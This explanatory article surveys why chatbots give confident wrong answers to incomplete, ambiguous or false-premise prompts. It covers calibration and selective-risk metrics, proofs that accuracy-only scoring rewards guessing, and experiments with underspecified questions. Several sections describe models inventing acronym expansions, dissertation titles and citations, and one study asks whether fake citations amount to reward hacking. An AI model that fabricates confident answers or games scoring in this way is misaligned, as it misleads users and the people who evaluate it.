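# Confident chatbot errors on incomplete or ambiguous prompts, and how they are monitored and corrected in use

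## Confident errors, incomplete prompts and how both are measured

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions using a large language model, a statistical model of text. Its wrong answers are often confident errors, meaning that they are stated without any sign of doubt. A confident error may be a false factual claim, a faulty inference, or an unstated assumption. Many occur because the user's question leaves out information that the answer depends on.

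*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone, a steroid, to give their dog. The vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but the owner does not mention the dog's weight. The chatbot might name a dose, such as 50 mg, which is right only for a 10 kg dog. It might ask what the dog weighs. Or it might give a dose and state the weight it assumes, such as 50 mg for a 10 kg dog, with 5 mg more for each additional kilogram.

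Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, counted how often each kind of reply occurs. They tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations, on questions from which they had removed details such as place, period and technical terms. On the questions from one benchmark with the most detail removed, an agent running GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 18.1% of runs and stated an assumption in 7.6%. In the remaining 74.3% it answered as if the question were complete. Two smaller agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked for clarification in about 1% of runs or fewer. Under three of the four kinds of omission, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports without one, but this may be because the agents state assumptions mainly when the most information is missing.

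### Four sources of error

Sometimes the model lacks the fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong, although the question was complete and had one correct answer.

The dog owner's prompt is missing a detail, and researchers call such prompts underspecified. Kirichenko and colleagues created more of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

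A prompt may also be ambiguous, meaning that it has several readings that call for different answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous prompts by what they leave open. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. Who played Annie depends on which of three films the user means, and the start date of a television series can differ between the United States and Britain. In the paper's random sample of 1,000 questions from a standard test set, 575 were labeled "ambiguous", and these broke down into 2,460 more specific questions, about four each. The line between ambiguous and underspecified prompts is not sharp. A question about "the president", for example, has many readings because it lacks a year.

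Lastly, the prompt may contain a false premise. "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has no correct answer because Einstein won only one, so a good reply corrects the premise.

More knowledge corrects only the errors that come from not knowing a fact. A model that had learned every veterinary textbook still wouldn't know a particular dog's weight, which only the owner can supply. With an ambiguous prompt, more knowledge may even add possible readings, since someone who has heard of only one *Annie* sees nothing to clarify. Su and Cardie attribute the limit to "missing intent rather than missing knowledge". A false premise is a partial exception, because a model needs the relevant fact to notice the mistake. But no further fact will supply the year of a prize that nobody awarded, so the model has to dispute the question, which is a different skill from answering it. Older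 results from Kirichenko and colleagues fit this account. Among Llama models released in 2024, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, or declined to give a definite answer, when they should have.

### How developers build a chatbot

Pretraining comes first. The model starts with random parameters, receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After a wrong prediction the training program nudges the parameters towards values that would have got it right, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes a reply one token at a time. For a prompt *x*, the probability of a whole reply *y* is the product of these steps:

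P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

No term in the product represents truth, and OpenAI points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* illustrates the consequence with a sentence that breaks off after "my friend Mr." It is easy to predict that a surname follows but impossible to predict which one, so the best guess is a common one such as "Smith".

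A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to behave like an assistant. They use examples of good replies, then human ratings of its answers, and more recently tasks that a program can check automatically, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. These later stages can reward a guess over "I don't know". Kirichenko and colleagues tested the effect in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after each stage. Training on example replies and human ratings improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but worsened it on prompts with missing context. That decline began with a sharp drop after training on example replies, perhaps because few of them involved incomplete prompts. Training on automatically checked tasks then reduced abstention again. These results are from 2024 models, but developers still use the same three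 kinds of training.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which a search program fetches documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them instead of relying on what it learned in pretraining. This helps when the model lacks facts. Su and Cardie gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, the same questions with and without retrieved passages. With the passages, average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. The passages also made the models less likely to ask what the user meant. The models rarely asked even without them, and the highest rate on ambiguous questions was about 5%.

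An answer can report retrieved sources accurately and still be wrong for the person who asked, as Wen and colleagues' tests of newer agents show. On one benchmark, removing much of the detail from the questions cut the GPT-5.4 agent's score for meeting the user's original need from 0.39 to 0.21. Across that benchmark and a second one, the share of its citations that supported the claims attached to them fell only from 70.9% to 68.8%. In one example, the full question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

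That is one reason to distinguish "confident error" from the more familiar "hallucination". OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements generated by language models. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) also counts contradictions of the user's own text and failures of logic. In August 2026, PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* reported a request to the editors of the Associated Press's style guide to drop the term, on the grounds that it is inaccurate and "industry-friendly". Astral Codex Ten objects that the word makes AI systems sound deranged, when they are acting like a pupil who would rather write something than leave an answer blank, and proposes "guesses" instead.

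"Guess" is a good description of the invented dissertation title. It fits the tonsil report less obviously, since that report contained no invented fact. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) offers a way to connect the two cases by treating failures to abstain as answers to a question other than the one the user asked. On that view, DR Tulu also guessed, but it guessed what the question was. It is less clear whether anything inside a model indicates that it is guessing in this way. Most of Su and Cardie's models had a real but crude ability to recognise ambiguity. When asked to judge questions, they could label 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly, but they also labelled many clear ones as ambiguous.

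### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. Good calibration does not require much knowledge. OpenAI's example is a small model that has learned no Māori. It can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

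Chatbots can also express confidence in words, in which case hedges such as "I think" should appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested this on a question-answering system built on the open model Qwen. Accuracy fell as the wording became less confident, from 79.9% for answers with phrases like "I am confident" to 41.7% for those with "I believe" or "likely" and 28.3% for those with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of the answers contained no such wording, so users had little indication of whether they were correct, and only 58.7% of them were.

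Coverage and selective risk describe what a model does with its doubts. Coverage is the share of prompts that it answers, as opposed to abstaining or asking a clarifying question. Selective risk is the share of those attempted answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) writes them, for *N* prompts with *C* correct answers and *E* errors, as

coverage = (*C* + *E*) / *N*, and selective risk = *E* / (*C* + *E*).

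Suppose a cautious chatbot receives 100 prompts, answers 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 20/80, or 25%. A bolder chatbot answers all 100 and gets 28 wrong, so its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 28%. The cautious chatbot has the lower selective risk, but it gives 60 right answers and the bolder one gives 72. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures because a model can lower its selective risk just by declining every hard prompt. If a model declines every prompt, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined.

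Which chatbot is preferable depends on what an error costs. On the 20 extra prompts the bolder one gains 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so it comes out ahead unless a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. For film trivia that seems a fair bargain. For drug doses it plainly is not. (The sum treats an abstention as worth nothing either way, which is hard on a chatbot that asks a good question and then answers correctly.)

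*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to manage this trade-off, which is to compute an uncertainty score for each answer and release the answer only if the score falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold can lower selective risk but also lowers coverage. The method works only as well as the score separates good answers from bad, and that depends on which of the four sources of error is involved. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave five small open models 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of them resting on a false premise, and tried to tell the two halves apart from the models' confidence in their answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the results lay between 0.50 and 0.58. Confidence was much better at separating right from wrong answers to sound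 questions, with scores of 0.64 to 0.84 on another test set. A threshold can therefore hold back many ill-informed answers and still release a fluent answer to a question with a false premise. Wagner's largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to leading products.

### Three chances to stop an error

To help prevent these errors before the model answers, users can write fuller prompts, retrieval can supply missing facts, and developers can train the model to notice when information is missing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey that groups abstention methods by whether developers apply them during pretraining, during the later training that shapes behaviour, or when the model answers. The simplest method is to instruct the model when to abstain, which increased abstention in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues. In *When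 and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng had less success instructing models to ask for clarification. Their models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing, so the team turned to training. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, ranks expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong. Under the October 2026 revision, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use judgment in situations that their instructions do not address.

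An automatic check, called a guardrail, can block or replace a model's answer before the user sees it. It may compare the answer with retrieved documents, or pass it to a model judge, a second language model that grades the first one's work. Judges also make mistakes; the one in *AbstentionBench* reached 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled. A check against sources can catch an invented citation, but it can miss errors that come from an incomplete prompt. It would probably have passed the report on tranexamic acid, where the error was the choice of subject.

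After a chatbot has given a wrong answer, the error can still come to light through ratings, complaints, corrections and reviews of past conversations. When the operator uses these to change the system, they form a human feedback loop. The change comes too late for the user who received the error, though it may protect later users, and it depends on somebody noticing the error. A dog owner who did not think to mention the dog's weight may not realise that the dose depended on it, and may well give the answer a good rating.

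## An unexplained acronym: why training and scoring reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" GPT-5 replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The chatbots made up all three expansions, though a diagram in the paper includes a real one, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots replied that it didn't know the acronym or asked where the user had seen it.

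The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and builds on a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The paper traces such answers to two causes. Pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. Developers then compare models on tests where a guess has a better expected score than "I don't know".

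### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

The argument about pretraining is a mathematical proof that links writing a text to judging whether a text is valid. Any language model can be used to make this judgement crudely, because it assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above some cut-off count as valid, and the rest count as errors. The proof shows that a model that classifies texts badly in this way must also write errors, unless its probabilities depart from the training text in a particular respect.

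Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into *V*, the valid ones, and *E*, the errors. The other symbols are:

- *p*, the probability distribution of the training text. The theorem assumes that this text is free of errors, so *p*(*E*) = 0.
- *p̂*, the distribution that the model has learned.
- err = *p̂*(*E*), the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- |*V*| and |*E*|, the numbers of valid texts and of errors.
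- errᵢᵢᵥ, the model's failure rate as a judge ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Half the texts in the judging test come from *p* and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The model counts a text *x* as valid if *p̂*(*x*) > 1/|*E*|.
- δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of all texts above that cut-off. It measures how far the model's total probability for those texts differs from their share of the training distribution.

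Theorem 1 of Kalai and colleagues is then

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The judge can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging test, but the model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. The judge rejects valid texts when they fall below the cut-off. When δ is small, the model gives the texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. At most |*V*| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts can account for little of that total and errors must account for the rest.

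For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no other information gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Each probability is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model, used as a judge, rejects every date. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes up half the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 1/2. No text is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual rate is slightly higher, at 364/365.

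The theorem allows a model to make no errors, but only if δ is large. A model that always writes "I don't know", for example, makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text never contains, so δ equals 1 and the lower bound drops below zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. OpenAI's preprint therefore limits its claim of inevitable errors to base models, which have only been pretrained. Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, a co-author, said in a talk about the preprint that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

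### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are much harder for a model to learn than spelling, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, while one person's birthday doesn't help to predict another's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate is roughly at least the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

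An estimate due to Alan Turing links the facts a model has seen once to its errors on facts it has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the share of birthdays that appear once in the training data indicates how often a question will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof. Training cannot depend on answers that are missing from the data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. On average, the judge then does no better on the missing answers than a coin toss.

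The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The corrections matter unless the data set is large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, a billion training examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%, but a million give only about 8%. The bound is also close to the best possible, because a simple method that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest at random has an error rate of roughly sr.

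Experiments support the general relationship. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, in some cases halved hallucination while making calibration worse, which is the trade-off one would expect from the δ in the theorem. The evidence from larger models is less direct. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models were more likely to invent information about concepts that were rarer in pretraining data, and reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones.

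Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every false statement. Most books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that in this case the model poorly stores information that the data did contain.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers could teach a model to abstain during the training that follows pretraining, but whether they benefit depends on how the model is scored. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even guessing an unknown birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns slightly more on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this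 kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in error rates, as two OpenAI models showed on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point, a penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

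"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten tests that featured on four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which asks for software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest "I don't know".

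This is a small sample of prominent tests, and one of the leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. Some tests do reward abstention. One on social bias includes a question about who probably planted a bomb, when the text gives no indication, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The authors argue that a few such tests cannot outweigh the main ones. A developer who adopts a method that reduces both hallucination and accuracy will drop down most of the leaderboards.

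### Stating the penalty in the question

Taking points off for errors changes the calculation. With a penalty of 1, the guess at 40% confidence has an expected score of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2, so abstaining is better. More generally, let *c* be the chance of being right and *L* the penalty for an error. A guess is worth making when

*c* − (1 − *c*)*L* > 0, that is, when *c* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold *t*. It is zero with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error produces the same threshold without negative marks.

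Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in exams and in machine learning. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the main tests instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. Without a stated penalty, nothing in the test indicates whether a model should be cautious or give its best guess.

In February 2026 they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, to see whether the scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. In this check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the user gets "I don't know". The table gives average scores per question, first for a single answer and then with the check.

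| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

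When the questions did not state a rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, but it also removed many errors. Subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 from accuracy gives the error rate, because the two differ by one point for each error. GPT-5's error rate fell from 44% to 14%, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. The check prevented about four of GPT-5's errors for every correct answer it lost, but someone who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

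The second column of scores shows that a penalty of 1 makes the check worthwhile even if the question does not mention the penalty. Stating the rule also improves the models' decisions about when to answer. Grok 4's score for single answers rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The accuracy gains of one or two points under a stated rule come from a second attempt at the question, not from abstention. With no penalty for errors, abstaining would have been pointless, so the team changed the check and had the model pick the better of its two answers.

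Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The check takes extra computation because the model has to produce two answers and a judgement each time. It also cannot catch an error that the model makes twice, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5 still answered 20% of the questions wrongly.

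### Training on human ratings

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how human raters may also reward guessing. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use their ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. A plausible made-up answer can then score higher than an admission of ignorance.

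The calibration evidence in OpenAI's preprint is now old. The preprint reprints charts from 2023 that compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, which favours answers that earn a higher reward. Vempala pointed out in the talk that this later training also reduced hallucination. A loss of calibration therefore does not prove that a model makes more false statements, and under Theorem 1, a model that has stopped making them must be miscalibrated. The practical harm is that the model's probabilities become a poorer guide to when it should abstain.

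Training on ratings does not always encourage guessing either, as the mixed results for Tülu 3 showed. According to the preprint, such training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

A more recent paper, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), compared open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters at successive stages of training. The models answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known works, some for obscure ones, and some had no correct citation. Models that had only been pretrained fabricated 4.8% of citations, while those with further training fabricated 56.7%. Across the twelve model versions in the main analysis, the gap between the two groups was 47.8 percentage points wider when the prompt explicitly asked for citations than when it did not. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect,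 so length alone does not explain the result.

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that scored only the surface features of citations, not whether the cited work existed. It rated the output of the further-trained models higher 86% of the time, because that output contained more citations. A rater who counts references without checking them would presumably do the same. Even so, Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven". The study had predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most encouraged it, but it did not. Also, a model that has simply learned to follow instructions will supply references when asked.

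### Disputed points

Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. Their experiment shows which methods a leaderboard would favour, but not how much developers care about the leaderboard. OpenAI itself released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions gave it a lower SimpleQA score than o4-mini. Naboulsi's study does not measure the influence of benchmarks on training either, and the paper acknowledges that doing so would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

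In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation entirely and argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer must always produce a next token, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true. In their view, incentives can change the style of the output but cannot give the model a basis for deciding when to abstain. They report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests by checking claims against a structured database and forcing an abstention when a claim failed.

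A model can learn to produce "I don't know", which is also a sequence of tokens, as Ackermann and Emanuilov accept. Their stronger claim is that the model cannot tell when to produce it, and the results for GPT-5-mini count against that. Without instructions to guess, the model answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When instructed to make its best guess, it answered 98.5%, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. If its accuracy on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, it got roughly 9% of the extra ones right. It had therefore mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, so it could distinguish, though imperfectly, between questions it could answer and those it couldn't.

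Either account could explain the external program's success. OpenAI's preprint uses a similar example to argue that hallucination is avoidable. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most of what people ask. Both examples have a selective risk of zero, meaning they make no errors on the questions they answer, but they answer too few questions for a general chatbot.

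According to the paper, search engines and larger models will not eliminate the problem, because some questions, such as one about a birthday that nobody has published, will remain unanswerable, and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing.

The preprint concedes that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with stated penalties measures whether a model can follow a rule it will seldom receive in practice. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one. That ranking fits any penalty greater than zero, and so any threshold from just above 0% to nearly 100%. A company that runs a medical chatbot could state a threshold in its standing instructions (the system message), as the preprint allows. A general chatbot would have to judge the stakes from the question.

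For incomplete prompts, the most important limit of both theorems is how they define an error. They assume that the prompt and the reply together settle whether the reply is valid. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the prompt or the reply makes that answer wrong, so the theorems do not apply to it. The preprint suggests that a future version of the analysis could add hidden context, which the grader sees but the model does not.

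The argument about scoring applies better here, because accuracy tests also give no credit for a clarifying question. But penalizing wrong answers does not fix this on its own. If a question has four equally likely readings, each with a different answer that the model knows, any one answer has a 25% chance of being the one the user wants. When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a guess is worth −0.5 on average, so the model should abstain. Asking the user a short question would be far better than guessing or abstaining, but a scale that covers only right, wrong and abstained gives no credit for asking, so some researchers reward useful questions directly. The two-answer check has a related weakness. If the model takes "phones" to mean mobile phones both times, its answers will probably agree, and a user who wanted to know about landlines will get an answer about mobile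 phones.

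## Factual questions with the subject left out

An answer about mobile phones is wrong only if the user meant landlines, so counting such errors requires knowing in advance what the user meant. Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions with known answers and removed the subject from each one. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the expected answer stayed the same. In May 2026 they put both versions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. This gave 710 replies to full questions and 710 to reduced ones. Because every question appears in both versions, a difference between the two sets of replies cannot come from one set of questions being harder.

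### Asking and guessing

The models answered 98.3% of the full questions. When the subject was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, and answered the rest. The error rate among the questions they answered (selective risk) rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

| Model | Asked or declined, reduced questions | Selective risk, full questions | Selective risk, reduced questions | Wrong answers without a hedge |
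|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |

All five models asked for clarification about equally often, but leaving out the subject made some models' answers worse than others'. Gemma 3's selective risk rose by 18 percentage points and Nemotron 3 Super's by only 3. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the reduced version of a question. It got only the full version right in 97 of these cases and only the reduced version right in 20.

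The models still answered 226 reduced questions correctly. Some of these questions narrow down the answer a good deal even without their subject. The original questions also come from public quiz and exam collections, so a model may have seen them in training and recognised the remaining text.

The models did worse on specialist questions than on general ones, with a selective risk of 57.4% against 34.0%. They got 28.9% of their answers to full general questions wrong, and 67.2% of their answers to reduced specialist ones. The subject matter may not be the reason, because more than half of the specialist questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

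### Why wrong answers did not become more common

Although selective risk rose, the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. The share that ended in a correct answer fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. In numbers of replies, the results were:

| Outcome | Full questions | Reduced questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 425 | 226 |
| Wrong answer | 273 | 245 |
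| Asked or declined | 12 | 239 |

Selective risk excludes the last row and divides wrong answers by attempts. This gives 245 out of 471 for the questions with the subject left out, compared with 273 out of 698 for the full questions.

Among questions that a model answered both with and without the subject, removing the subject added 77 wrong answers on balance (97 minus 20). But judging by the published counts, the models asked for clarification on about 106 questions that they got wrong even in full, so asking removed slightly more wrong answers than guessing added.

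An operator who counts only wrong answers would see a small improvement here, while users would get a correct first answer about half as often. Judging the models by that drop is too harsh in one respect, because users can answer a clarifying question, but the experiment stopped after the model's first reply. The models asked about or declined 229 reduced questions whose full version they had answered, and they had got about 123 of those full versions right. As a rough estimate, if every user had supplied the missing subject, a little over half would have received a correct answer.

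*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* offers a way to think about the others. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) lists four conditions under which a clarifying question is ideal:

- A direct answer would have been wrong.
- The question is relevant and the user can answer it.
- The model could not have found the right answer without the user, for example by searching.
- The model knows the answer once the user has explained.

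In the paper's tests, direct answers were often wrong, but the models also often failed in the last condition because they lacked the fact. When a model lacks the fact, a clarifying question only delays the error, and the model would do better to abstain.

### How the guesses were worded

Two of the study's authors also coded the wording of each answer. They counted phrases such as "I think" or "might" as hedges. Plain statements and answers with weaker qualifiers such as "likely" went into a middle category, and words such as "definitely" made an answer assertive. By this standard, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, and only 2.1% were assertive. Most of the wrong answers were flat statements, as were most of the correct ones.

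Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But the models hedged too rarely for this to help much, and using wording to tell right answers from wrong ones scored only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

The wording of the answers also rarely showed that the question was incomplete. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures imply that nearly half of the unhedged answers to reduced questions were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions (5.7%) stated which subject the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The team found these with a text search, which may have missed unusual phrasings. Similarly, the GPT-5.4 research agent stated an assumption in 7.6% of runs, although it was writing long reports.

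Sadi and colleagues point out that one would expect this behaviour if tests reward guessing, but they did not examine the cause in their experiment.

### How far the results reach

The test conditions may have discouraged the models from asking questions or adding caveats. Their standing instruction was to answer "accurately and concisely". Three ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and the two Gemma models ran with reasoning switched off. The study included no proprietary models, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial chatbots would respond to the same questions.

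The question set is small and has some flaws. Fourteen of the 142 questions refer to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, so even their full versions are unanswerable. Among the other 128, selective risk rises from 34.1% to 48.8%, a slightly larger increase than in the main result.

The clarification rate depends on a correction that the team made after scoring. The two raters had agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness, but both had usually made the mistake of marking a reply wrong when it only asked for the missing subject. The team then reviewed 468 replies with the help of an AI assistant and changed 247 labels to abstentions, 238 of them on reduced questions. Apart from one reply that ran out of space, those 238 are the only abstentions on reduced questions in the final results. Under the original labels, the models would have appeared never to ask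 for the missing subject, and selective risk on reduced questions would have been roughly two thirds. The correction follows the study's scoring rules, and the team published every changed label next to the original.

### Questions that look complete

A reader can tell from the words "this chief" that something is missing. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls such cases surface-detectable. It distinguishes them from knowledge-dependent ambiguity, as in "Who played Annie?", which a reader can notice only by knowing about the possible answers.

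The standard collection of questions for studying ambiguity, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), contains many of this second kind. It takes 14,042 questions from an existing test set and lists the plausible answers to each, with a more specific question to match each answer. Over half of the questions were ambiguous.

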